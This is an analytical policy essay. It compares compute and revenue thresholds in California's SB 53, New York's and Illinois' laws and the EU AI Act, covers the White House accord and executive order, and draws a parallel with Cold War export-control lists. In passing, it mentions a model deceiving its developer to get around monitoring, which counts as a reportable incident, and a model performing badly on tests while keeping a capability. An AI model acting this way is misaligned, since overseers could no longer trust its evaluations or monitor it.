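The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 has no numerical trigger. It uses "super intelligence" to mean simply AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no legal requirements. The companies later agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task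 force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

President Trump's June 2 executive order is also voluntary. It lets companies submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). It also tells three agencies to work with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities (CGTN, 2026). The companies agreed to a detailed framework for the reviews in August, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had not released it. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The framework may well contain a threshold, but the public cannot tell.

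None of the three congressional proposals is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials would then need to measure capability, which has no agreed unit.

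| Measure | Trigger | Is the trigger countable? | Main duties | Are the duties countable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | 10²⁶ training operations; $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | Yes | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on models and incidents; protect whistleblowers | Mostly not, apart from deadlines |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Same as California | Yes | Publish and follow a framework; report on models and incidents; file a statement of ownership | Mostly not, apart from deadlines |
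| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | Same as California | Yes | California's duties, a statement of ownership and an annual audit | Mostly not, apart from deadlines |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | A company's signature | No | Internal controls and checks, outside auditor, board committee | No, apart from the later deadline |
| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | Most powerful models; details confidential | Unknown to the public | Let the government review models before release | Only the 30-day limit |
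| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier models; wording not final | Not settled | Evaluations; possible order blocking a model | Mostly not |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models; wording not final | Not settled | Approval before release | Mostly not |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models; wording not final | Not settled | Evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on capability growth | Mostly not, unless the government sets a growth limit |

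### What is left of premise 1

All three measures in the table that bind companies use numbers to determine which companies they cover. The EU's AI Act mostly does too. None of these laws sets a number for how safe a model must be. If premise 1 means that AI law mostly works through counts, I think the table is strong evidence against it.

The agreement among the states is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the three numerical triggers are closer to one decision that two other legislatures adopted than to three separate choices. New York copied whole passages from California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois modelled its law largely on the other two.

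Whether a trigger is a lever is also debatable. Raising the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations would change who has to publish a framework, but not what the framework must contain. The threshold affects how a company builds its models only if the company trains a smaller model to stay below it, or if the duties change what the company does.

The voluntary measures help explain why the laws have numerical triggers. An accord needs no threshold to identify the companies it covers, because they have signed it, but a company that could be fined needs to know in advance whether the law applies. SB 53 contains a version of this legal-certainty argument for counts. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple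 the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The review also gives California a way to replace a number that has stopped working. SB 53 endorses the principles of the working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and says policymakers should be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value. Officials who wanted a number only to protect themselves would have little reason to invite an annual review of it. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature may ignore.

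A different sample of policies would support premise 1 much more strongly. Chip export rules directly restrict something countable, and much of the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law that subsidises chip factories and research, works through sums of money. Proposed international agreements on AI also rely largely on controlling hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals into 34 kinds. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations. Only three of the 34 kinds of measure draw mainly on human sources, such as whistleblowers, and those three are meant to find hidden chips. The sample is skewed because the paper is about hardware and leaves out proposals without detailed enforcement measures. Still, governments that do not trust each other would have an obvious reason to prefer rules about chips, which inspectors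 can count, to promises about safety culture.

Companies comply with the state laws largely by publishing documents such as a framework, a report or an audit summary, so Scott's term "legible" fits these requirements better than "countable" does.

### How judgement can turn into paperwork

Some of these duties are much easier to enforce than others. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about risk or breaks its own framework. Spotting a missing document only requires knowing when it was due. To prove that a company broke its framework, the attorney general has to find out what happened inside the company and convince a court that it fell short of wording the company chose.

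Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks should make the frameworks matter, but it also gives companies a reason to write them vaguely. A promise of 500 hours of testing before every release is much easier to break than a promise of suitable testing. The penalty may therefore lead to frameworks with fewer specific commitments.

If officials pursue only late and missing documents, duties written to require judgement will become counts in practice. It is too early to know whether this will happen, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

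Incident reports are the most likely to end up as a number. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about them. A rising total could mean that models are causing more trouble or that companies are reporting it more honestly. Companies also have some freedom over what to report. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that wants a low total can decide that a worrying episode did not meet that standard. Campbell's law would apply as soon as politicians started comparing the totals.

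Audits could avoid this, because Illinois requires an opinion on whether senior staff have real power. But they could also become another checklist, since an auditor who isn't sure how to assess that power can confirm that the organisation chart names a responsible executive who attended the meetings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, whatever the rules on conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House Accord. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but the question also applies to Illinois, where the law requires "demonstrated competence" without naming anyone to certify it.

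### Money, staff and attention

The table gives each measure one row, regardless of how many resources the government commits to it. SB 53 also provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

None of the state laws sets a budget or staff size for the office that will enforce it. New York and Illinois charge each large developer a proportional share of the running costs, so their offices will need little public money. An office with three lawyers would probably mainly check dates, while one with thirty engineers could read the frameworks closely and challenge their contents.

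The statutes set dollar amounts for penalties. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for violations after the first. For a company that barely passes the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Failing to file the ownership statement in New York or Illinois costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. Companies may care more about the embarrassment than about sums this small.

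The accord drew more political attention than the June order, though it has fewer numbers. PPC Land reported that Trump signed the order, which sets a 30-day limit, without a livestream or public ceremony. The heads of the leading companies crowded around a table at the White House for the accord, which contains four layers of qualitative promises and no threshold. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Politicians can evidently gain from promises that nobody can count, as Mayhew's account of public statements would suggest.

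An inventory of official texts can also miss what governments do outside them. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Nobody could have predicted this from the order's place in the table, and for those weeks the withdrawal probably mattered more to Anthropic than anything in SB 53.

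## Training-compute thresholds as a stand-in for risk

The EU's AI Act and the three American state laws all use training compute to decide which models need extra attention. How well compute works as a proxy for danger depends on how developers build models, which has changed a good deal since the first such thresholds appeared in 2023.

### How a count became a legal trigger

The AI Act's original framework dealt with AI systems in the context of their use, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation. After ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds to identify them. CERRE criticises this reliance on a single number as a shift away from technological neutrality.

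A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it (European Commission's *Recital 111*). These rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)).

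In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above either threshold had to report to the government their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order required companies to report these precautions but not to take them. President Trump revoked it on taking office, along with many other orders, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. The revocation is therefore little evidence of whether the thresholds were working.

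In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model that its developer had officially reported as above the European threshold, and a few more, including GPT-4, that outsiders estimated to be above it. No developer had officially reported a model above the general American threshold, which was ten times higher and meant for models that did not exist yet.

### Estimating a model's training compute

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and a *token* is a word or piece of a word. For each token of training text, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

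training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Both figures are roughly four times the European threshold and less than half the American one.

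A regulator can check the result against the hardware. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips usually manage between 20 and 60 per cent of their peak speed during training. At 40 per cent, the run would take about 67 days, so a regulator would have reason to question a developer that reported the same chips and a one-week run. The two methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most. That is accurate enough to tell which side of the threshold Llama falls on, but not accurate enough for a model just below it.

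Finding an undeclared training run is also harder than checking a declared figure. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, keeping a register of large computing clusters and requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers. They doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. Training compute is therefore harder to count in practice than in principle.

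It is also unclear which operations to count. The Act's total includes fine-tuning, but Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds little and other companies may repeat it many times. Erben and colleagues would count only operations that directly change the parameters of the released model. This leaves out most of the operations used to generate artificial training data, which the Act counts. When a developer combines several models into one, they would count only the largest, so combining ten models of 10²⁵ operations each would give a total of 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide operations.

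### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler describe compute as a "very crude proxy for risk" because the links between the two are imperfect. More compute tends to reduce a model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, because people can misuse the model in worse ways and will rely on it more.

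The main argument for training-compute thresholds is that compute can be estimated early and is hard to fake. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main run that it will cross the threshold. A government can then require protection against theft before training finishes, whereas a test of the finished model would come too late.

A developer that cuts training compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, but a developer can make a model do badly on a test while keeping the capability the test is meant to detect.

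Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chip time for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million. A high threshold therefore exempts most universities and small companies.

After this first filter, tests and risk assessments would determine what the developer has to do, and the developer could drop early precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Most AI rules would not depend on compute, because a hiring tool trained with little compute can still discriminate and a small model can still infringe copyright. European law already uses a similar filter for online platforms, which have to assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU.

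The alternative to a compute threshold is to test every model directly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would mean thousands of expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger, and that only the largest companies could afford them. This argument would weaken if tests became cheap enough to run on every model.

The legal scholar Samuel Carey is more critical, arguing that "systemic risk" in the AI Act works less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a proxy for uncertainty about these models. Heim and Koessler would probably accept part of this. They say regulators impose requirements because the models might be dangerous, not because anyone is sure they are, and that the threshold can rise as understanding improves.

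### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker made a well-known case against compute thresholds in 2024 as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) sets out the argument for policymakers. Cohere develops models, so it has a commercial interest in where regulators set any thresholds.

One objection is that training compute does not reliably track capability. Developers can improve a model by removing duplicate or poor training data, changing its design, or giving it tools and more time to reason. Some small models therefore beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a few tasks, models get worse as training compute grows.

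The comparison with BLOOM is weaker than it looks because it counts only parameters, while compute also depends on the amount of training text. A model a tenth of the size that trains on ten times as much text uses the same number of operations. Aya 23 is also about two years newer than BLOOM, so the example mostly shows that methods improve over time, not that compute is a poor guide to which of this year's models are most capable.

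The stronger objection is that two models with the same compute can differ greatly in danger because of their training data, their developers' safety work, and where people use them. Thresholds work better in fields where the link between the measurement and the harm is well understood, and Cohere gives birth weight and the distance between aircraft and obstacles as examples. No one has established a comparable link for training compute.

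Cohere also warns that thresholds could divert people working on AI safety from risks that already exist. The neglect premise requires this crowding out, but Cohere presents it as a possibility rather than something it has observed.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how thresholds can serve as a filter and misdescribes the laws that use them. The two sides disagree more about whether a crude proxy for risk is good enough than about how crude training compute is as a proxy.

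### How the proxy decays

Even a threshold that picked out the right models when lawmakers chose it will drift. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which improved algorithms for language models were worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months:

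compute needed = original compute × (½)^(t ÷ h)

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, it halves four times in three years. A capability that once took 10²⁵ operations would then take 10²⁵ ÷ 16, or about 6.3 × 10²³. If the compute halved every eight months, the figure would be 4.4 × 10²³. At the nine-month rate, a capability that first appeared at 10²⁶ operations would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about two and a half years.

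The nine-month estimate predates most models that reason at length before answering, so the current rate could be quite different. Erben and colleagues note that efficiency gains at the largest scales are too expensive to measure and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A smooth curve probably makes the decay look more predictable than it is.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, leaves much of the compute behind a model uncounted. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ operations training a model with 400 billion parameters, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens of training text. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10²³. Even if the regulator counts both steps, the smaller model's total is about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the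 European threshold. That total excludes the 10²⁶ operations used to train the larger model. The smaller model will usually be weaker than the larger one, but it may be far stronger than one would expect from its count.

Fine-tuning can also change a model using little compute. Erben and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to prefer better answers. Applied to a model of Llama's size, it took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 80,000 times fewer than the original training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was modest, but such methods can improve particular capabilities much more. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

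The EU's AI Office proposed to presume that a company modifying someone else's model takes on the systemic-risk duties if the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ operations. The office knew of no modification that large, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous while using far less compute than the threshold.

Inference compute is even harder to fit into a threshold because users choose how much to use after the regulator has classified the model. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Working through a million tokens of reasoning takes about a thousand times as many, but the model's training total stays the same. In the example from *Beyond Training*, extra inference makes up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. A model at a tenth of the European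 threshold could then match one at ten times the threshold.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected such improvements to be incremental and unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in training compute. The 2025 study that Heim co-wrote with Erben describes the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities as having weakened. Heim, one of the threshold's main defenders, has thus become more cautious about it, though the study still calls compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

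### The unchanged European threshold

The European threshold was still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's text of the Act as of July 27, 2026. The Commission can, and in some circumstances must, change it by a *delegated act*, a measure it can adopt without a new law.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the existing one would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed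 to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

There are good arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Developers have increased the compute behind leading models by about four times a year, so a threshold meant to follow those models has to rise. But if the aim is to catch every model with a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve.

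A threshold that tracks the largest training run quickly diverges from one that tracks a fixed capability. Suppose the largest run takes 10²⁶ operations and both thresholds start at a tenth of that. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, the first threshold will reach 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years. The second will have dropped to about 6.3 × 10²³, about a thousand times lower. A speaker quoted by Pinsent Masons described both pressures, saying that many models were probably above the threshold and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

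Heim and Koessler think efficiency gains set only the fastest rate at which a threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at defending itself, for instance because AI helps companies fix security flaws, the same capability becomes less dangerous, so the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise.

This is mixed evidence for premise 2, that incentives explain the preference for counts better than merit does. Slow legislation is a poor excuse for the delay, since the Commission does not need a new law. But an official who cared only about merit might also hesitate between two defensible numbers a thousandfold apart. Keeping the old number is also cautious in one respect, because it covers more of the newest models each year. The requests from France and Germany fit the idea that a numerical limit gives lobbyists an exact target, though the two countries have not got what they asked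 for so far.

### Possible repairs

Each of the main alternatives would catch something that a fixed compute threshold misses, but it is usually harder to check, or can't be checked as early or as independently.

| Trigger | What it could catch better | When the result is available | Cost to countability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly updated compute threshold | Models at the current frontier | Before training | Small, but future thresholds are harder to predict |
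| Capability tests | Distilled and efficiently trained models | After at least some training | Large: no agreed unit, and results are hard for outsiders to verify |
| Number of users | Harm from widespread use | After release | Small, though regulators must define a user and rely on company records |
| Company revenue or spending | A large company's models, whatever their compute | Before training | Small, but the number says little about a particular model |
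| Designation by officials | Dangerous models that the counts miss | Whenever officials have enough evidence | Complete, because officials use judgement |

The threshold could update automatically to a tenth of the largest known training run, but developers would have to plan around a competitor's decisions. A leading company might also announce an enormous run to push the threshold up, or keep quiet about one to hold it down. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by an expert body, with reviews twice a year, but companies can time their announcements to influence those too. The California report on frontier AI policy would go further and allow the metric itself to be replaced.

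Capability tests address the decay most directly. One study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from a varied set of tests. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a statistical method, principal components analysis, can compress many scores into a few. Regulators could then compare these with the scores of the most advanced models. The resulting number would depend on which tests the regulator chose and how the testers worded the questions, and an outsider would need access to the model to check it. Heim and Koessler add that proving a model lacks a capability is particularly difficult.

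Heim and Koessler also consider *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given performance, 10²⁵ operations with that method count as 2 × 10²⁵. This would keep a threshold from becoming outdated as algorithms improve, while still measuring it in operations. But researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use, and the adjustment may require companies to reveal their methods. Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now.

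*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. This measure suits risks such as bias, which grow with use. It would be a poor trigger for rules on a model that a company uses only internally, or one that a few criminals could use to cause a disaster.

Revenue triggers, which the American state laws combine with compute, would on their own cover a rich company's small models, including many harmless ones, and miss a dangerous model from a start-up. The Commission's power to designate individual models could fill such gaps, but officials have to learn about a model before they can designate it, and thresholds are partly a way to bring models to their attention.

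### Which objections apply to a filter

A compute threshold can be a useful filter for choosing which models to test even if most of the models it selects are not dangerous. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and 20 models exceed the threshold, including four of the dangerous ones. Treating the threshold as a measure of danger would mislabel 16 of those 20 models, but using it as a filter lets the regulator find four of the five dangerous models by testing 20 models instead of 200.

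Hooker's point that large models may be harmless applies to the 16 false alarms. The objection is serious if crossing the threshold permanently commits a developer to expensive measures, but minor if the developer only has to report and run tests. The American order used its threshold almost entirely to select models for scrutiny. Under the AI Act, classification also brings duties to reduce risks and secure the model. But the developer can contest the classification, and the code of practice can make the necessary measures depend on test results.

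Even a threshold used only as a filter works less well as compute becomes a poorer proxy for risk. If distillation and longer reasoning move two more of the dangerous models below the threshold, the regulator tests the remaining 18 models and finds only two dangerous ones. The test results would not reveal the change, because nobody has tested the three dangerous models below the threshold.

The best defence of compute thresholds is that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Better algorithms and more inference help large models too, so the largest may stay ahead even as smaller ones improve. A threshold can then give governments early warning and some time to prepare before smaller models catch up. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, governments would have about two and a half years before a capability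 that first appeared at 10²⁶ operations could be reached with less than 10²⁵, and less time if developers distil the first model.

That warning does not stop anyone from misusing the cheaper models once they exist. Regulators could lower the threshold to cover them, but would then have to examine many more models and still would not know how much inference compute a user might add.

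## Products or know-how: the Cold War dispute over export controls

Long before anyone proposed a compute threshold, American officials disagreed about whether to control a technology through its products or through the skills needed to make them. Products were easier to control than skills, which engineers carried in their heads. An exporter could describe a machine on a licence application, and a customs officer could stop it at the border. In 1976 a Pentagon task force concluded that the government was putting too much of its effort into controlling products when know-how mattered far more. Congress wrote much of this thinking into law three years later, and the Pentagon then spent three decades trying to turn it into a list of technologies.

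### CoCom and its list

During the Cold War the Western allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949, to keep a joint list of goods they agreed not to sell freely to communist states. The historians Krige and Daniels (2023) describe CoCom in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*. By the 1970s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom rested on an informal agreement, so each government issued export licences under its own laws and promised to follow similar rules towards the Soviet bloc, China and a few other countries.

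The allies often disagreed about what was dangerous. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to force British, French and West German firms to break contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European governments refused to give way, and the United States eventually backed down.

Their laws also differed, and some members had the legal power to control exports of products but not of technical data. A joint policy was therefore easier to build around products, however important people thought know-how was. This legal difference, rather than officials' incentives, probably explains part of the preference for products.

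CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and little power over what they sell.

### What the Bucy report found

The Defense Science Board task force is usually remembered by the name of its chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), drew on four panels covering airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (which include computer chips). Most panel members came from companies such as Boeing, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and Intel.

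All four panels concluded that design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things", was the most important thing to protect. If a country's engineers learn to design jet engines, instead of the country just buying one, they can build more, improve them and use the same skills elsewhere, and nobody can take the knowledge back.

The panels ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they work.

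| Rank | Ways of transferring technology |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in high-technology areas; processing equipment with know-how |
| 7–12 | Engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
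| 13–17 | Licences without know-how; product sales without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

A turnkey factory is a complete plant that a foreign supplier builds and hands over ready to run. In every industry, turnkey factories and the next three methods got the top score, and the last five methods got the lowest. Licences appear at three levels because a bare patent licence only gives the buyer permission to make something, while other licences come with teachers who show the buyer how to make it.

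Methods of transferring technology are effective when the supplier keeps helping. The buyer's engineers ask a question, try out the answer, and return with new problems, often for several years. According to the panels, taking a finished product apart rarely revealed current manufacturing methods. For example, examining a chip under a microscope does not show how the factory kept its rejection rate down.

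The task force admitted that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary" and warned against treating it as precise. The ranking still made know-how legible, in Scott's sense, without counting it. An official who knew nothing about jet engines could use it to tell which applications needed an expert.

The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence requests a day. Only 20 to 25 were for communist countries, and officials dealt with about a third of these within three weeks. They seemed to give every request equal emphasis, whether it was for a product sale or for a more active transfer, such as training or a joint venture. The task force called this emphasis "inverse to the need". If 18 of 20 requests were for product sales, for example, nine-tenths of the effort would go into the requests that transfer the least know-how.

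This clearly describes crowding out, which the neglect premise requires, but the task force inferred it from the equal treatment of requests and gave no figures for staff hours. Its members also had interests in the outcome. Exporters wanted faster decisions on products, and the task force suggested answering 90 per cent of requests within ten days. A review in Phenomenal World of Daniels and Krige's work adds that the Defense Department, short of money after Vietnam, wanted more authority over exports. An outside count of how officials spent their time would have been more convincing, though neither interest makes the finding wrong.

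The task force still supported some countable levers. It wanted tight control over *keystone equipment*, the specialised machine that completes a production line when everything else on the line is general-purpose. Officials can name and count such machines. ASML's chipmaking machines would fit the description today. The task force also wanted to keep controls on the few products of direct military significance, so its proposal combined a much shorter list of controlled items with closer scrutiny of relationships between companies.

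The task force expected controls only to preserve *lead time*, the number of years by which the United States was ahead. Officials should refuse a licence if the technology would be a leap for the buyer, but they could approve it if the technology was a small step that the buyer would soon take anyway. Judging this requires knowing how good the buyer's factories are and how quickly they are improving, which a specification sheet doesn't show. The task force therefore wanted people who currently practised the technology to make the assessment, with help from intelligence agencies.

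Computers did not fit well into the distinction between products and know-how. The task force thought that merely having a large computer would train Soviet programmers and give managers experience of running complex systems. If so, selling the product also transferred some of the know-how. For some large machines, the American seller had to keep staff on site and submit monthly accounts of how the customer used the computer. The task force doubted that sellers would report their own customers, and a military calculation could go unnoticed in the accounts. Washington nevertheless continued to control computers as products, and by the 1990s it was limiting supercomputer exports by speed.

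### From a principle to an 800-page list

The Export Administration Act of 1979 was a compromise that tightened control over technology with clear military uses and freed much of the rest, according to the historian Stefan Link in Epstein, Link and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIV-8* (2022). The roundtable discusses Daniels and Krige's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), a history of American export controls with a chapter on the Bucy report.

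The act required the Defense Department to identify technologies whose export would significantly advance another country's military systems. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), by the audit office of the US Congress, sets out what the department had to consider:

- arrays of design and manufacturing know-how;
- keystone equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing;
- goods that come with sophisticated know-how for operating, applying or maintaining them;
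- keystone equipment that would give insight into the design and manufacture of an American military system.

The first three come almost word for word from the Bucy report. The result was the Militarily Critical Technologies List, first published in 1980.

Bucy had hoped to simplify the system by concentrating on know-how. In their reply in the roundtable, Daniels and Krige say this had "precisely the opposite effect", because by the early 1980s the new list ran to 800 pages. The Commerce Department kept its own list of controlled goods, which also continued to grow. The index to that list grew from about eight pages in the late 1950s to 78 in 2022, with 17 entries for acoustic systems alone.

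Daniels and Krige take this growth as a sign that controls have expanded over the long run. Mark Wilson, another historian in the roundtable, doubts this, citing earlier histories in which controls tightened and loosened in cycles. Page counts can't settle the disagreement, since an index also gets longer when officials describe the same goods more precisely.

Congress had asked for a list of know-how, but the way the Pentagon compiled it may have defeated that purpose. Working groups of experts from government, industry and universities wrote a datasheet for each technology, giving the parameters and values at which it became militarily critical. By 2013 there were more than 500 datasheets in 20 sections. Much of what the experts wrote down seems to have been measurements of products, because a parameter usually describes what a thing can do, such as how fast a processor runs, and not the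 skill needed to make it. An Army official later complained that the list focused too much on components and materials.

### Why export officials did not use the list

Complaints about the list began almost immediately. In 1982 GAO reported that the Commerce and State departments and private industry found it too vague for everyday decisions. In 1996 the Air Force told its staff not to use the list for export decisions because they could not rely on its accuracy.

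GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that nine of the 20 sections had not changed since 1996, although the target was an update every four years. The experts were volunteers, and some had no time to take part. Some working groups left each member to decide what "militarily critical" meant. More than a third of the officials who were supposed to check the updates said they lacked the expertise, and a quarter did not look at them. If a reviewer sent no comments within 30 days, the programme counted that as agreement.

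The programme had about $2 million a year for all this. The Army, which told GAO that its own researchers could track foreign technology better, was spending about $1.7 billion a year on science and technology. The list might seem to have failed because it was underfunded.

The Pentagon then tested that explanation, largely by accident. After the 2006 audit it doubled the budget to $4 million, which programme officials considered enough, and updated every section at least once. Export officials still did not use the list. Funding later fell to about $1.5 million, and in 2011 the department stopped the regular updates, disbanded the working groups and took the public version off its website. Commerce and State officials told GAO that this had not hindered their licensing work.

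The Pentagon office that advises on export licences had 50 engineers and an informal network of specialists in industry and the armed forces. Its officials preferred asking these people to consulting a reference list that was always somewhat out of date. The list was of little use to them because it could not replace expert judgement, which they largely relied on to regulate technology, roughly as Bucy's approach required.

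But judgement has drawbacks too. An official from the list programme warned that the informal approach left no record for later analysis and did not ensure objective, repeatable results. An exporter who suspects favouritism might make the same objection. Porter's engineers had to write down their calculations for much the same reason.

The list also satisfied some users outside export licensing. Counter-espionage staff used its broad categories to sort reports of foreign attempts to obtain American technology, and did not need the precision that licensing officers wanted. When the updates stopped, the counter-espionage staff planned to write their own reference.

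The DoD Inspector General (2016), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, called the list ineffective. A year earlier, the Pentagon had asked to be relieved of its legal duty to keep the list, but the Commerce Department objected that this could complicate the yearly renewal of export control law. The duty therefore remained in force, though nobody was updating the list. Export officials relied instead on the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods and the State Department's list of munitions.

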